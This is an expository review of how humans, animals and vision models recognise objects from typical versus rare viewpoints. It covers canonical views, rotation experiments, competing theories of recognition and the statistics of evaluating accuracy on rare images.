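# Typical and rare views as a test of visual generalisation in humans, animals and machines

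## What makes a stimulus typical or rare, and why the difference tests generalisation

Visual generalisation is the ability of a person, animal or computer program to recognise something in an image that differs from those they have learned from. From the front and a little above seat height, a kitchen chair shows a backrest, a seat and four legs, and almost anyone can name it at once. From directly underneath, it shows a flat panel with four legs pointing at the viewer. People seldom look at chairs from this angle, and few photographs show it. Testing an observer on both views helps show whether they have learned something about chairs that applies beyond the usual pictures, or little more than the pictures themselves.

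Researchers have compared typical and rare stimuli in this way since the 1980s, first in studies of how people name objects and later with animals, infants and vision models.

### Poses, views and rotations

The pose of an object is its position and orientation relative to the viewer or camera. A view is the two-dimensional image of the object from one viewpoint. Researchers describe all the views using a view sphere, an imaginary sphere around the object on which each point is a possible viewing direction. *ObjView-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for programs that plan where a camera should go, places virtual cameras on such a sphere, all aimed at the centre. A patch of surface counts as visible if it is the first thing that a straight line from the camera hits, so the amount of surface visible from each direction can be measured. Each direction also has a frequency, the share of an observer's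 past looks that came from there, which is much harder to measure.

Those looks are not spread evenly. Even *Every9D-22M* (2026), a collection of 22.8 million frames from videos of everyday objects, is slightly biased towards frontal views and towards cameras a little above the horizontal. People also prefer some views to others. An object's canonical view, a term from the early naming experiments, is the one that people rate as best and from which they usually name the object fastest. For most objects it is an oblique view that shows much of the surface.

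An object can rotate in two ways relative to the viewer. Rotation in the picture plane only turns the image, as when someone turns a photograph upside down on a table. Rotation in depth brings different surfaces into view. From the pavement, a bus on its roof looks much like an ordinary side view turned through 180 degrees, and all the features that identify it as a bus are still visible. If the bus is on its side, someone on the pavement sees its roof or underside, and the windows and doors may be completely hidden.

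### Four kinds of rarity

*The Role of Typicality in Object Classification* (2016) describes typicality as graded, with no simple boundary between typical and atypical images. The word "rare" covers at least four different situations, which tests often don't separate.

A chair seen from below is a rare view of a common object. A theodolite (a surveyor's instrument for measuring angles) is a rare object, even from its most recognisable angle. Someone who has never come across one cannot name it, however good they are at recognising objects from odd viewpoints. A cow on a beach is a common object in a rare setting. A blurred or noisy photograph of a cow in a field is an example of image distortion, because the animal, its pose and its surroundings are all ordinary.

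A few kinds of stimulus make up most of experience, and the many kinds that each occur rarely form what statisticians call a long tail. Clerkin and Smith (2022), in *Real-world statistics at two timescales and a mechanism for infant learning*, measured a long tail of objects using head cameras on 14 infants, about nine months old on average, over 87 mealtimes. They analysed 40 kinds of object. The ten kinds most often in view appeared in 83% of mealtimes on average, compared with 45% for all 40. Bananas were among the rare ones. The 40 were the kinds most often seen or named from a longer list, so the full tail must be longer than these figures suggest.

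The four kinds of rarity have different effects on the same system. For *OOD-CV-v2*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected photographs of ten kinds of object, such as buses, chairs and bicycles, and chose most of them so that each differed from the training images in only one respect. They tested ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network. Its accuracy was 83.9% on ordinary test images, 76.1% on unfamiliar poses, 71.5% in unfamiliar weather and 65.1% in unfamiliar surroundings. The accuracy drop, which is accuracy on typical stimuli minus accuracy on rare ones, was therefore 7.8 percentage points for pose and 18.8 for surroundings. When pose and surroundings were both unfamiliar, accuracy fell to 43.5%, a drop of 40.4 points, compared with 26.6 for the two separate drops added together.

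Remedies for one kind of unfamiliarity do not carry over to another either. Zhao and colleagues also trained the network on artificially altered copies of its images. The best of these methods raised accuracy in unfamiliar weather to 75.6%, but accuracy on unfamiliar poses stayed at 76.0%. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) had reported a similar split. The largest networks of the time were closing the gap to people on 17 types of distortion, yet 38 networks lost between 14.5% and 45.5% in accuracy when objects were in unusual poses. These losses are much bigger than the 7.8 points for ResNet-50, probably in part because the poses were stranger. Poses can be unusual to different degrees, so a drop in accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how far the test views were from the usual ones.

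### Rarity depends on the observer

An image is in-distribution for a system if it comes from the same range, and with the same frequencies, as the images the system learned from. It is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it lies outside what that system learned from. Zhao and colleagues point out that OOD data can be defined only relative to a reference set of training data. In their study, three annotators went through the training set and removed images that were too similar to the OOD test images.

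Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, argue that "out-of-distribution" (OOD) has no clear meaning for humans, who learn from a lifetime of uncontrolled experience. They measure difficulty instead. They take human accuracy on a distorted set of images, convert it to log-odds, subtract the corresponding figure for undistorted images, and divide by the standard deviation of the undistorted figures. This puts distortions such as blur and noise on one scale, so they can be compared. But the scale measures how hard an image is for people, and an image can be hard without being rare. For example, heavily blurred images would be hard to recognise even for someone who had looked at blurred pictures all their life.

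Experience also differs between people, and one's own face is a case that isolates its effect. The canonical view of a familiar face is the three-quarter view, halfway between front and profile. Laeng and Rouw found that the canonical view of one's own face is closer to the front, the view people see most often of themselves. *Testing the reliability of hands and ears as biometrics* cites their result to support the claim that a view becomes canonical mainly through frequent exposure. By the same reasoning, the underside of a car is a rare view for most drivers but a typical one for a mechanic. Whether it is rare for a web-trained model would have to be checked in the model's training data.

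### What a rare stimulus can reveal

Suppose that one observer stores every view it has seen and gives each new image the label of the most similar stored view. Another turns each image into a description that leaves out the viewpoint, such as "a flat seat on legs, with an upright back". Both name familiar views correctly, so testing them on more familiar images won't distinguish them. Unfamiliar views will, because they have no close match among the stored views, so the first observer's accuracy falls while the second's stays the same.

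Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a simple network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same layout. When the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned location and ignored shape. At least three rules fitted the original images: shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Moving the shapes shows whether a network uses the location rule, but testing for the pixel rule requires changing their size. An unfamiliar stimulus can reveal that a network relies on a rule only if it changes the answer that rule gives, so a network can pass a test on blurred images and still fail on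 chairs seen from below. The cow on the beach is a similar test, because a network trained mostly on images of cows on grass can score well by detecting grass.

Pinto, Cox and DiCarlo (2008), in *Why is Real-World Visual Object Recognition Hard?*, showed that ordinary photographs can be a misleading test of object recognition. They built a deliberately crude model from filters that respond to edges, roughly like the first stage of visual processing in the primate cortex, with no mechanism for handling changes in pose, position or size. On a standard collection of photographs in 102 categories, it reached 61% or 67% correct, depending on the number of training examples, which was as good as or better than most of the leading systems of the day. They then tested it on a task that looked far easier, telling cars from planes, but varied the pose, position and size of the objects. As the variation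 grew, accuracy fell to the 50% expected from guessing. Training on roughly fifteen times as many images raised accuracy by only a few percentage points.

*Interpreting the orientation of objects* (Harris, 2024) reviews two families of theory about human vision, which correspond to the stored views and the viewpoint-free description. In viewpoint-dependent theories, memory holds one canonical view or several familiar ones, and the brain transforms a new image until it matches. In view-invariant theories, memory holds an object's parts and the relations between them. These theories make less clear-cut predictions than the two imaginary observers. A system that interpolates between stored views should do fairly well on views that fall between them, and decline gradually further out. A system that relies on parts should fail when a rotation hides the parts. Both theories can therefore explain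 a drop in accuracy, but they differ in where on the view sphere they predict it. According to *Viewpoint dependence and scene context effects generalize to depth rotated three-dimensional objects*, researchers now overwhelmingly agree that human recognition is neither purely viewpoint-dependent nor purely view-invariant, and that the task and the stimuli determine which pattern appears.

### Averages and sampling error

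Rare stimuli are by definition a small part of any natural sample, so a poor result on them barely changes the average score. In a test with 980 typical images and 20 rare ones, for example, model A might get 99% of the typical images and 30% of the rare ones right, while model B gets 97% of both right.

| Test set | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 980 typical, 20 rare | 97.6% | 97.0% |
| 500 typical, 500 rare | 64.5% | 97.0% |

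Model A scores higher on the natural test even though its accuracy drops by 69 points from typical to rare images. Both averages are correct. If one image in fifty really is rare, 97.6% is a fair forecast of Model A's everyday score. But it is close to useless as a measure of generalisation, so accuracy on typical and rare images should be reported separately.

Separate reporting creates a difficulty of its own, because 20 images are very few. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for the standard error of an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ independent items:

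$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $p = 0.30$ and $n = 20$, the standard error is about 10 points. Reducing it to 2 points requires $0.21 / 0.02^2 = 525$ images. The formula is also unreliable when $n$ is small. A model that gets all 20 images wrong would have a standard error of zero, as if the result were certain. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that intervals based on this formula are usually too narrow for small test sets. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which avoids this problem. For 6 correct out of 20, the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 15% to 52%.

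The figure of 525 also assumes that the images are independent, which many views of a few objects are not. If a model fails on one picture of an odd-looking chair, it will probably fail on others. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this effect by testing a language model on school mathematics problems. Across repeated draws of 100 problems, the standard deviation of the scores was 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the set contained ten variants of each of ten templates. The textbook correction multiplies the variance by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of items per source and $\rho$ is the correlation between items from the same source. With ten views of each object and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 5.5, so 525 images carry about as much information as 95 independent ones.

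### Rare, or merely uninformative?

An observer may score low on an unusual view either because it has seen too few similar views or because the view shows too little of the object. These causes are distinct but hard to separate, because people tend to look at and photograph objects from the sides that show the most.

Center, Gephart and colleagues (2022), in *Typical viewpoints of objects are better detected than atypical ones*, separated the effect of an unusual view from the effect of hidden features. They flashed pictures of household objects for about a tenth of a second, each followed by a mask (a scrambled pattern that cuts short the processing of the picture). Participants only had to decide whether they had seen an intact object or a melted-looking version of one. With rotation in depth, accuracy was 86% for typical views and 79% for atypical ones. With rotation in the picture plane,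 which makes a view unusual but hides nothing, it was 86% and 83%, a difference that did not reach statistical significance. A repeat with 43 people again found no reliable difference in sensitivity. Yet participants had rated the picture-plane rotations as less typical than the depth rotations, at 2.4 against 3.3 on a seven-point scale where lower meant less typical. The number of pixels that the object filled did not explain the result either, so accuracy probably depended on which features were visible.

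That is good evidence that missing information matters, but it does not rule out an effect of rarity. The participants were detecting objects, whereas people naming objects get slower as the picture is rotated away from upright, even though everything remains visible.

Some views show so little of an object that experience can hardly help. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues, 2024) calls these accidental views. In them, the camera happens to line up with the object so that its structure is hidden, as when a painting is seen exactly edge-on. The researchers tested CLIP, a model that learned from 400 million images with captions, on pictures of household products. The correct category was among its five best guesses for 68.7% of stable views, 42.6% of views they classed as out-of-distribution (OOD) and 3.0% of accidental views. The OOD class needs some caution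 because the researchers identified it by grouping the model's internal responses and inspecting samples, without counting how often such views occurred in the training data. Even so, a test that mixed OOD and accidental views would penalise CLIP for failing to use information that the images barely contained.

Every result with rare stimuli raises two questions. The first is whom the view is rare for, and the second is whether it is hard because it is rare or because it shows less of the object. Training records can show how rare a view is for some machines, and controlled rearing can do the same for some animals. If people can name the object in the same images when given plenty of time, the images contain enough information to identify it.

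## Naming familiar objects from good and bad viewpoints

The term "canonical view" comes from Palmer, Rosch and Chase (1981), who compared several ways of finding the best view of an object. *What object attributes determine canonical views?* (Blanz, Tarr and colleagues, 1996) reports four experiments with 15 familiar objects. In the first, participants ranked 12 photographs of each object by how good a view each gave. The photographs showed the front, back, side and top, and views at 45 degrees to these. In the second, participants imagined an object from its name and described how much of each surface they could see. In the third, they took their own photographs of the object. Participants favoured oblique views in all three tasks.

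In the fourth experiment, participants named each object from its best view, its worst view and two views in between. The worse the view, the longer they took. People would probably not notice such a delay in themselves. Bülthoff, Edelman and Tarr (1994), in *How are three-dimensional objects represented in the brain?*, give the example of a tricycle seen from straight ahead. Once viewers know what it is, they find it hard to believe that they did not recognise it immediately.

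These naming times do not show whether people name the best views faster because those views are more familiar or because they show more of the object.

### The views people choose

Twelve photographs show an object from only a small fraction of the possible viewpoints. Blanz and colleagues let 64 people turn computer models freely on a screen, with no time limit, and asked which views they would choose for a brochure. For cows, cars and chairs, most choices fell into two clusters, one on each side of the front. On average, these views were 35 to 42 degrees to the side of the front and 8 to 15 degrees above the horizontal.

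Many choices fit both explanations. Participants almost never showed a car from below, a view that is both unfamiliar and uninformative. They showed aircraft from above and below, but avoided views exactly level with the wings, where each wing shrinks to a line. They turned a teapot so that both the spout and the handle were visible. Right-handed people tended only slightly to put the handle on the right, so ease of grasping seems to have mattered little.

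In a second experiment, 45 people read an object's name, formed a mental image of it and then turned a model of it to match. They chose straight front and side views much more often than the brochure group had. For the aeroplane, they preferred the level views that the brochure group had avoided. Most imagined a shoe from directly above, as its wearer sees it, though the instruction to picture a "right shoe" may have encouraged this. Palmer and colleagues had found the same preferences whatever the task, but these results suggest that an object's best view may depend on the task. Blanz and colleagues suggest that a good photograph carries as much information as possible, while a mental image has to be simple enough to hold in mind.

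Blanz and colleagues concluded that familiarity matters more than geometry, partly because participants had no shared favourite view of made-up objects. They did still avoid views that hid a part or flattened the shape. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because an irregular object may have several equally informative views. The way participants oriented the models on the screen is better evidence. They set 85% of the chairs within 5 degrees of upright, but left a made-up object at many different angles. Tilting a picture hides no part of the object, so the preference for upright chairs must come from something people know about chairs.

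### Equal exposure, unequal views

With new objects, experimenters can control how often people see each view. Edelman and Bülthoff (1992) showed participants unfamiliar shapes, some like bent paperclips and others like amoebas, turning through a wide range of views. They then asked participants to recognise the shapes in still images from the same sequence. Participants had seen all the test views equally often, yet they recognised some faster and more accurately than others. Different people tended to find the same views easy. According to Blanz and colleagues, the differences between views shrank in a second session.

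Unequal exposure during the experiment cannot explain this result. Geometry is the obvious alternative, but Cutzu and Edelman (1994) later found that some people had difficulty with paperclip views that others recognised very accurately. They suggested that people coded the same paperclip differently, for instance as a Hebrew letter or as a star. If so, experience from outside the laboratory still affects which views of a new object are easy to recognise.

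He and Ogmen (2024), in *The roles of symmetry and elongation in developing reference frames*, tested two geometric properties directly. They analysed data from seven people in each experiment, including one of the authors. Participants looked at meaningless black shapes in a virtual-reality headset, which removed cues such as the edges of a screen. The shapes were rotated only in the picture plane, and each appeared equally often at every angle tested. Participants judged whether they were seeing the original shape or its mirror image, and learned from feedback. They were fastest when the shape was aligned with its main axis of symmetry, and slower the further it was turned from that orientation. Elongated shapes gave the same pattern around their long axis. When the two axes pointed in different directions, elongation determined the fastest orientation.

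He and Ogmen treated 0 and 180 degrees as equivalent and reversed a participant's data when response times fell towards 180 degrees, which biases the results towards a rising slope whatever the shape. However, the same processing gave no reliable slope for round shapes with no main axis, so the difference between shapes with and without a main axis is stronger evidence than the rising slope alone.

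### The optical-flow model

Stewart, Fleming and Schütz (2024), in *A simple optical flow model explains why certain object viewpoints are special*, propose a geometric measure that needs no record of what people have seen. Optical flow is the movement of points across an image when an object or its viewer moves. The model works on a computer mesh, a surface made of many connected points, and has five steps:

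1. Take one view of the object and the view after a further turn of 5 degrees about the vertical axis.
2. Match the surface points that are visible in both views, and ignore those visible in only one.
3. Work out how far, and in what direction, each point has moved in three dimensions.
4. Project these movements onto the flat image and average their lengths. This gives one flow value for the starting view.
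5. Repeat for 72 views around the object, plot the values as a curve, and measure how steep the curve is at each view.

If $p_i(\theta)$ is the position in the image of point $i$ when the object is at angle $\theta$, and $N$ points are visible in both views, the flow value is

$$F(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\lVert p_i(\theta + 5^\circ) - p_i(\theta)\right\rVert$$

If a pig faces the viewer and its snout is 50 cm from the axis it turns around, a 5-degree turn moves the snout about 4.4 cm sideways in the image, ignoring perspective. If the pig is side-on, the same turn moves the snout mostly towards or away from the viewer, so it shifts only about 0.2 cm in the image. A point on the near flank, 15 cm from the axis, shifts about 1.3 cm. Flow is therefore high in front and back views and low in side views. The curve of flow against viewing angle is nearly flat at its peaks and troughs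 and steep between them, at the oblique views. The model identifies special views by this flatness.

Stewart and colleagues tested how well people notice small turns. Participants saw two views of an object side by side for half a second and judged whether they were the same. For 32 of 34 objects, they noticed a 5-degree turn more easily from the front or back than from an oblique view. For the 13 objects for which the researchers had meshes, the steepness of the curve predicted the size of this advantage. The researchers then asked 50 people to turn ten made-up objects until the "front" faced them. The choices clustered around the peaks and troughs of the curve, though nobody had seen the objects in use.

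These tests did not measure how quickly people name objects. The model picks out straight front, back and side views, which people in the mental-imagery experiment often chose, but the views people name fastest are usually oblique. The model may also depend on experience. Stewart and colleagues suggest that people learn from animals and other everyday things that fronts tend to be narrow and symmetrical, and then apply this to new shapes.

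### Turning a picture without hiding anything

Rotating a picture in its own plane also separates frequency from geometry. Jolicoeur (1985), in *The time to name disoriented natural objects*, asked 16 students to name 36 watercolour drawings, each shown at six angles 60 degrees apart. The first time the students saw the drawings, they took 129 milliseconds longer to name upside-down drawings than upright ones. Errors stayed between 3% and 5% at every angle and did not follow the naming times, so a test of accuracy alone would have missed the effect.

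The delay was larger for black-and-white line drawings. Turning these by 120 degrees added 280 milliseconds on first viewing, compared with 102 for the watercolours. Jolicoeur suggests that colour helped because it looks the same at any angle. Half of the line drawings showed objects that people rarely come across. Students took 190 milliseconds longer to name these in the first round, but rotation slowed the naming of rare objects no more than that of common ones.

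Practice reduced the effect of rotation, but only for the drawings that people had practised on. In a third experiment, 36 students named one set of drawings five times, at different angles, and then moved on to a new set. The delay for rotated pictures was as large for the new set as it had been at the start of the first, so the students had not acquired a general skill of reading tilted pictures.

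Unusual orientation alone therefore slows naming, but Center and colleagues found that it has much less effect on detecting intact objects. They set each participant's exposure time to give about 82% correct answers, and measured sensitivity with $d'$, a score that allows for any tendency to answer "intact" when unsure. Rotation in depth lowered $d'$ from 2.70 to 2.32. Rotation in the picture plane lowered it only from 2.86 to 2.77, and from 2.83 to 2.76 in the larger repeat. The combined picture-plane data were about five times as probable if rotation made no difference as if it made one.

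Rotation may still have a small effect on detection. People responded 12 milliseconds more slowly to rotated pictures in the first picture-plane experiment, and Center and colleagues calculate that they would need 243 participants to have a good chance of confirming a difference in sensitivity as small as the one they saw there. To explain the contrast with Jolicoeur's results, they suggest that naming depends on later stages of processing than detection does, and that picture-plane rotation mainly disrupts those later stages.

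Rotation in depth also makes objects harder to name. In *The Combined Effects of Plane Disorientation and Foreshortening on Picture Naming*, Lawson, Humphreys and Jolicoeur (2000) combined tilting with foreshortening, in which rotation in depth compresses the object's outline. Each change made objects harder to name, and the effect of one did not depend on the other. This result is consistent with the two changes disrupting different steps in recognition, but does not prove that they do.

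### Mental rotation and its critics

Jolicoeur proposed that people name a tilted picture by first turning a mental image of it upright. As evidence, he compared naming with a task in which 12 students decided whether a tilted object would face left or right if it were upright. Psychologists widely believe that people make this judgement by mental rotation, because response times rise steadily with the angle. Between 0 and 120 degrees, these times rose about as steeply as the times for naming pictures on first viewing.

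But the two tasks differ in other ways. Practice reduced the effect of rotation on naming but not on left–right decisions. Upside-down pictures were easier to name than the trend from smaller angles would suggest, while errors in left–right decisions jumped to 18.8% at 180 degrees. Jolicoeur could explain the effect of practice by supposing that people store each new view they see, so a later picture needs less turning to match one of them.

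Jolicoeur, Corballis and Lawson (1998) ran a more direct test, making pictures appear to rotate while people responded to them. If people turn a mental image, apparent motion in the same direction should help them and motion in the opposite direction should slow them down. The apparent motion had these effects on left–right decisions but no effect on naming speed.

Lawson and Jolicoeur (2003), in *Recognition thresholds for plane-rotated pictures of familiar objects*, tested whether difficulty grows in proportion to the angle of rotation. They flashed a line drawing for 33 milliseconds, followed by a mask, and asked participants to pick its name from a list of 126. After each wrong answer, they showed the drawing again for slightly longer, up to 250 milliseconds. The table gives the average exposure that 42 participants needed.

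| Angle from upright | Exposure needed | Never identified |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 83 ms | 1.1% |
| 30° | 87 ms | 2.9% |
| 60° | 105 ms | 5.3% |
| 90° | 103 ms | 5.8% |
| 120° | 117 ms | 8.7% |
| 150° | 111 ms | 7.9% |
| 180° | 109 ms | 4.2% |

The exposure needed jumped between 30 and 60 degrees and again between 90 and 120, but otherwise hardly rose. All three groups of participants showed this pattern. Mental rotation at a constant speed should have added the same amount for every 30 degrees. Jolicoeur's earlier experiments used steps of 60 degrees, which would have hidden the jumps, since the values at 0, 60 and 120 degrees lie fairly close to a straight line.

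Lawson and Jolicoeur suggest that a picture tilted by 30 degrees may be close enough to a stored upright view to match it directly. They also found that rotation caused more trouble for objects that people easily confused with others. People made an average of 38 wrong guesses per object for the third of the objects most affected by rotation, compared with 17 for the least affected third. For example, people often mistook the sheep for a cow.

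This result counts against a single process of steady rotation, but it concerns exposure time rather than naming time. Someone could take in a tilted picture before the mask appeared and rotate the remembered image afterwards. The experiment with apparent motion is stronger evidence about naming.

Some researchers still defend mental rotation. He and Ogmen argue that the steady rise in their participants' response times shows its role in recognising objects. But the participants were telling shapes from their mirror images, and Bülthoff and colleagues had already warned against drawing conclusions about recognition from such tasks. Telling a shape from its mirror image requires distinguishing left from right, which recognising a chair does not. He and Ogmen reply that mirror images are useful because they force people to compare whole shapes, while an easier task would let them rely on a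 single distinctive feature. That may be true, but people naming a chair can use any feature that identifies it.

Naming times that rise with the angle do not prove that people mentally rotate images. Times would also rise if people stored several views of each object and took longer to match a picture the more it differed from the nearest stored view.

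## Recognising new objects from views never shown

If people recognise a chair equally fast from every side, they may remember its parts and how they fit together, or they may have seen chairs from every side and remember each view. It is hard to tell which, because nobody can list all the views of chairs that a person has seen. Tarr (1995) points out in *Rotating objects to recognize them* that this ambiguity complicates studies that use letters, digits and everyday objects.

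Participants have seen an invented object only from the views the experimenter has shown them. A remembered description of the object's parts should still let them recognise it from a new view, while remembered views should help less the further they are from the new one.

The objects in a set also have to resemble each other. *Mental Rotation and Orientation-Dependence in Shape Recognition* (Tarr and Pinker, 1989) describes an experiment by Eley in which people recognised letter-like shapes equally fast at every angle. Each shape contained a conspicuous feature, such as a small closed curve or a triangle, so people could look for that feature alone. To prevent this, many researchers gave all the objects in a set similar parts and varied only the arrangement. Critics later objected that this also removed the information people normally rely on.

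### What each theory predicts

The best-known part-based theory, proposed by Biederman in 1987, holds that people remember an object as a few simple volumes, called geons, and the relations between them. Cylinders and wedges are examples of geons. People can identify a geon from its non-accidental properties, which are properties of its edges that rarely change as the object turns, such as whether an edge is straight or curved and whether two edges are parallel. Metric properties, such as a part's length or the angle at which it joins another part, look different from each viewpoint. "A vertical cylinder on a wedge" still describes the object after a turn of 50 degrees, so the theory predicts equal performance for all views that show the same parts. Performance should drop abruptly when a turn hides a part or reveals a new one.

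In alignment theories, such as Ullman's (1989), memory holds a three-dimensional model of each object. The visual system matches a few features of the image to features of the model, works out the rotation that lines them up, and compares the rotated model with the whole image. It does this for every stored model and chooses the best match. Errors should be rare for any view from which the object's pose can be worked out. Response times may still rise with the angle of rotation if the system rotates the model gradually.

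Ullman and Basri (1991) showed that a system can manage without a three-dimensional model by combining stored views. Suppose an object turns around a vertical axis, and ignore perspective. A point at sideways position $X$ and depth $Z$ appears at horizontal position $x_\theta = X\cos\theta + Z\sin\theta$ after a turn of $\theta$. If memory holds the views at 0 and 75 degrees, then for every point on the object

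$$x_\theta = \frac{\sin(75^\circ-\theta)}{\sin 75^\circ}\,x_{0} + \frac{\sin\theta}{\sin 75^\circ}\,x_{75}$$

Halfway between the stored views, at 37.5 degrees, both weights are 0.63. At −37.5 degrees, outside the stored range, the weights are 0.96 and −0.63, and the formula is just as exact. This theory therefore predicts equally good recognition between the stored views and beyond them.

When the camera moves upwards, however, the height of a point in the image depends on its depth. Each point has the same height in both stored views, so these heights contain no information about depth. A system that calculates new heights only from stored heights will fail on views from above, but one that also uses the horizontal positions can recover the depth and should succeed from every viewpoint.

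In view interpolation, which Poggio and Edelman proposed in 1990, each stored view produces a response that is strongest for that exact view and weakens with distance. The system adds up the responses and recognises the object if the total passes a threshold. With stored views $v_i$, weights $w_i$ and a response width $\sigma$, the total for a new view $v$ is

$$R(v) = \sum_i w_i \exp\left(-\frac{d(v,v_i)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

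where $d$ is the distance between two views. A view between two stored ones gets support from both, but a view outside the pair gets almost all its support from one.

The table gives the errors each theory predicts after someone has learned two views on the same circle around an object.

| Theory | Between the two views | Beyond them | At right angles to their circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts | low if the same parts show | low if the same parts show | low if the same parts show |
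| Alignment with a 3D model | low | low | low |
| Linear combination, heights from heights only | low | low | high |
| Linear combination, mixed coordinates | low | low | low |
| View interpolation | lowest | rising with distance | rising with distance |

### Surprise orientations

Tarr and Pinker taught people three made-up characters, called Kip, Kef and Kor. They looked a little like letters, and each had a short "foot" that marked the bottom. Participants learned the characters upright, by tracing and drawing them. They then practised naming them on a screen, and pressed a pedal when one of four similar, unnamed characters appeared.

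In one version of the experiment, 12 people practised with the characters at 0, 105 and 210 degrees clockwise from upright. At first, naming time rose by 2.59 milliseconds for each degree away from upright. After 12 blocks of practice, in which they saw each character 96 times at each angle, the rise was only 0.49 milliseconds per degree. By then, participants could have formed a description that worked at any angle or stored three separate views.

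The researchers then showed the same characters, without warning, at 24 angles spaced 15 degrees apart. In the first 96 trials, naming time rose by about 4 milliseconds for each degree from the nearest practised angle, or about 300 milliseconds at 75 degrees. Naming stayed fast at the practised angles. If people had formed a description that worked at any angle, they should have named the characters just as fast at the new angles.

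The effect shrank as the test went on. Over all 768 surprise trials, response time rose by 1.47 milliseconds per degree. Tarr and Pinker think participants were already storing the new views. In a version with three surprise blocks, the extra time did fall from block to block.

The exception was between 60 and 120 degrees, where naming time rose steadily with distance from upright, as if practice at 105 degrees had not helped with nearby views. Tarr and Pinker suggest that people sometimes mentally turn a character to upright even when another stored view is closer, but they could not explain why this happened only in that range.

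Participants might also have been checking whether each character was a mirror image, which would bring back the problem with left–right tasks. In a further experiment, Tarr and Pinker told participants that a character and its mirror image had the same name. At first, naming times for the version participants had practised drawing still rose by 3.65 milliseconds per degree. Times for the mirror images hardly changed with angle. Tarr and Pinker suggest that people flipped these through depth, which takes a 180-degree turn whatever the starting angle. When 14 other people learned both versions from the start, they took longer to name both at larger angles.

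All these rotations were in the picture plane, so they hid no part of an object. Bülthoff and colleagues report similar results from Tarr's doctoral research, which used seven solid objects made of cubes and also rotated them in depth. After long practice, people named the objects about equally fast from all the practised views. For new views, naming times and errors rose with distance from the nearest practised view.

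These results support stored views over a single description that works from any viewpoint, but they do not show how people match a new view to the stored ones. Tarr and Pinker proposed that people mentally rotate the new view to the nearest stored one, partly because recognition times rose at about the same rate as in classic mental rotation tasks. But interpolation could produce the same rise if responses take time to spread between stored views.

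### Bent wires

Bent wire is useful for these experiments because almost the whole object is visible from every side, so a difference between views is less likely to come from missing parts. In *The Effect on Form Perception of Change of Orientation in the Third Dimension*, Rock, Di Vita and Barbeito (1981) first tested flat wire figures. They asked 36 people to rate how attractive each figure was, so that nobody would try to memorise it. Participants then saw figures for half a second each and said which ones they had seen before.

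People recognised 94% of the figures shown face-on at the same angle both times, but only 36% after a quarter turn in the picture plane. Swapping left and right reduced recognition only slightly, to 83%. Rock and colleagues concluded that people describe a figure by its top, bottom and sides, and treat the two sides as equivalent. If so, turning a three-dimensional wire around a vertical axis should not affect recognition, because the top and bottom stay where they are. But a quarter turn around this axis did reduce recognition, which surprised the researchers. They concluded that the description depends on how the object looks from the viewer's position.

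Participants did not know that the figures might be turned. The researchers replaced three people who reported rotating the figures mentally and recognised most of them. According to Rock and colleagues, people generally recognise a turned figure at once if they know it has been turned. The low scores therefore measure what people recognise spontaneously, which may be less than they could work out.

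In a later study with bent wires, Rock and DiVita (1987) found that performance fell to chance when the object was only about 40 degrees from a familiar view. This was partly because the objects were made of wire. When Farah and colleagues filled in the same wire outlines with a smooth clay surface, making them look like potato crisps, people recognised them far more accurately after similar turns. Bülthoff and colleagues suggest that a more regular shape makes it easier to predict how an object will look from another side.

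### Between, beyond and at right angles

Bülthoff and Edelman (1992) designed an experiment to distinguish between the theories. They showed each participant a computer-generated object from two viewpoints 75 degrees apart on a horizontal circle. At each viewpoint, the camera swung 15 degrees to either side, which gave a sense of the object's three-dimensional shape. Participants then saw single still images and decided whether each showed the same object or one of many similar ones. They received no feedback on their answers.

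The test views lay in three regions of the view sphere. Some were on the arc between the training views, some were on the same circle but outside this arc, and the rest were on a circle at right angles to it, through one of the training views. The researchers also ran the experiment with the training views on a vertical circle. The table gives the mean error rates.

| Arrangement of training views | Between | Beyond | At right angles |
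|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | 9.4% | 17.8% | 26.9% |
| Vertical | 17.9% | 35.1% | 21.7% |

Repeating the experiment with the same people and objects gave the same pattern. Alignment and the mixed form of linear combination predict low errors everywhere, so neither explains why errors nearly doubled from views between the training views to views beyond them. The other form of linear combination predicts the most errors at right angles. This was true for horizontal training but not vertical, where views beyond the training pair were much harder. This form also predicts no difference between the views in the first two columns.

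Bülthoff and colleagues conclude that the results fit interpolation best. They add that the results rule out alignment only if it makes no errors of its own. A version that estimated pose less accurately further from the training views might also predict more errors there.

A simple calculation, with numbers chosen for illustration rather than fitted by Bülthoff and Edelman, shows how interpolation can produce both orders. Both training views have the same weight and a Gaussian response with a width of 40 degrees. The calculation treats the view sphere as a flat plane and multiplies vertical distances by 1.5, so that vertical turns count for more. Each test view is 37.5 degrees from the nearest training view before this stretching.

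For horizontal training, a test view halfway between the training views is 37.5 degrees from both. Each contributes $\exp(-37.5^2/3200) = 0.644$, for a total of 1.29. A test view beyond the pair is 37.5 degrees from the nearer training view, which contributes 0.644, and 112.5 degrees from the other, which contributes only 0.019. For a test view at right angles, the 37.5 degrees are vertical and count as 56.25, so the nearer training view contributes 0.372 and the other 0.064. The table gives the totals, and a higher total should mean fewer errors.

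| Arrangement of training views | Between | Beyond | At right angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | 1.29 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| Vertical | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.66 |

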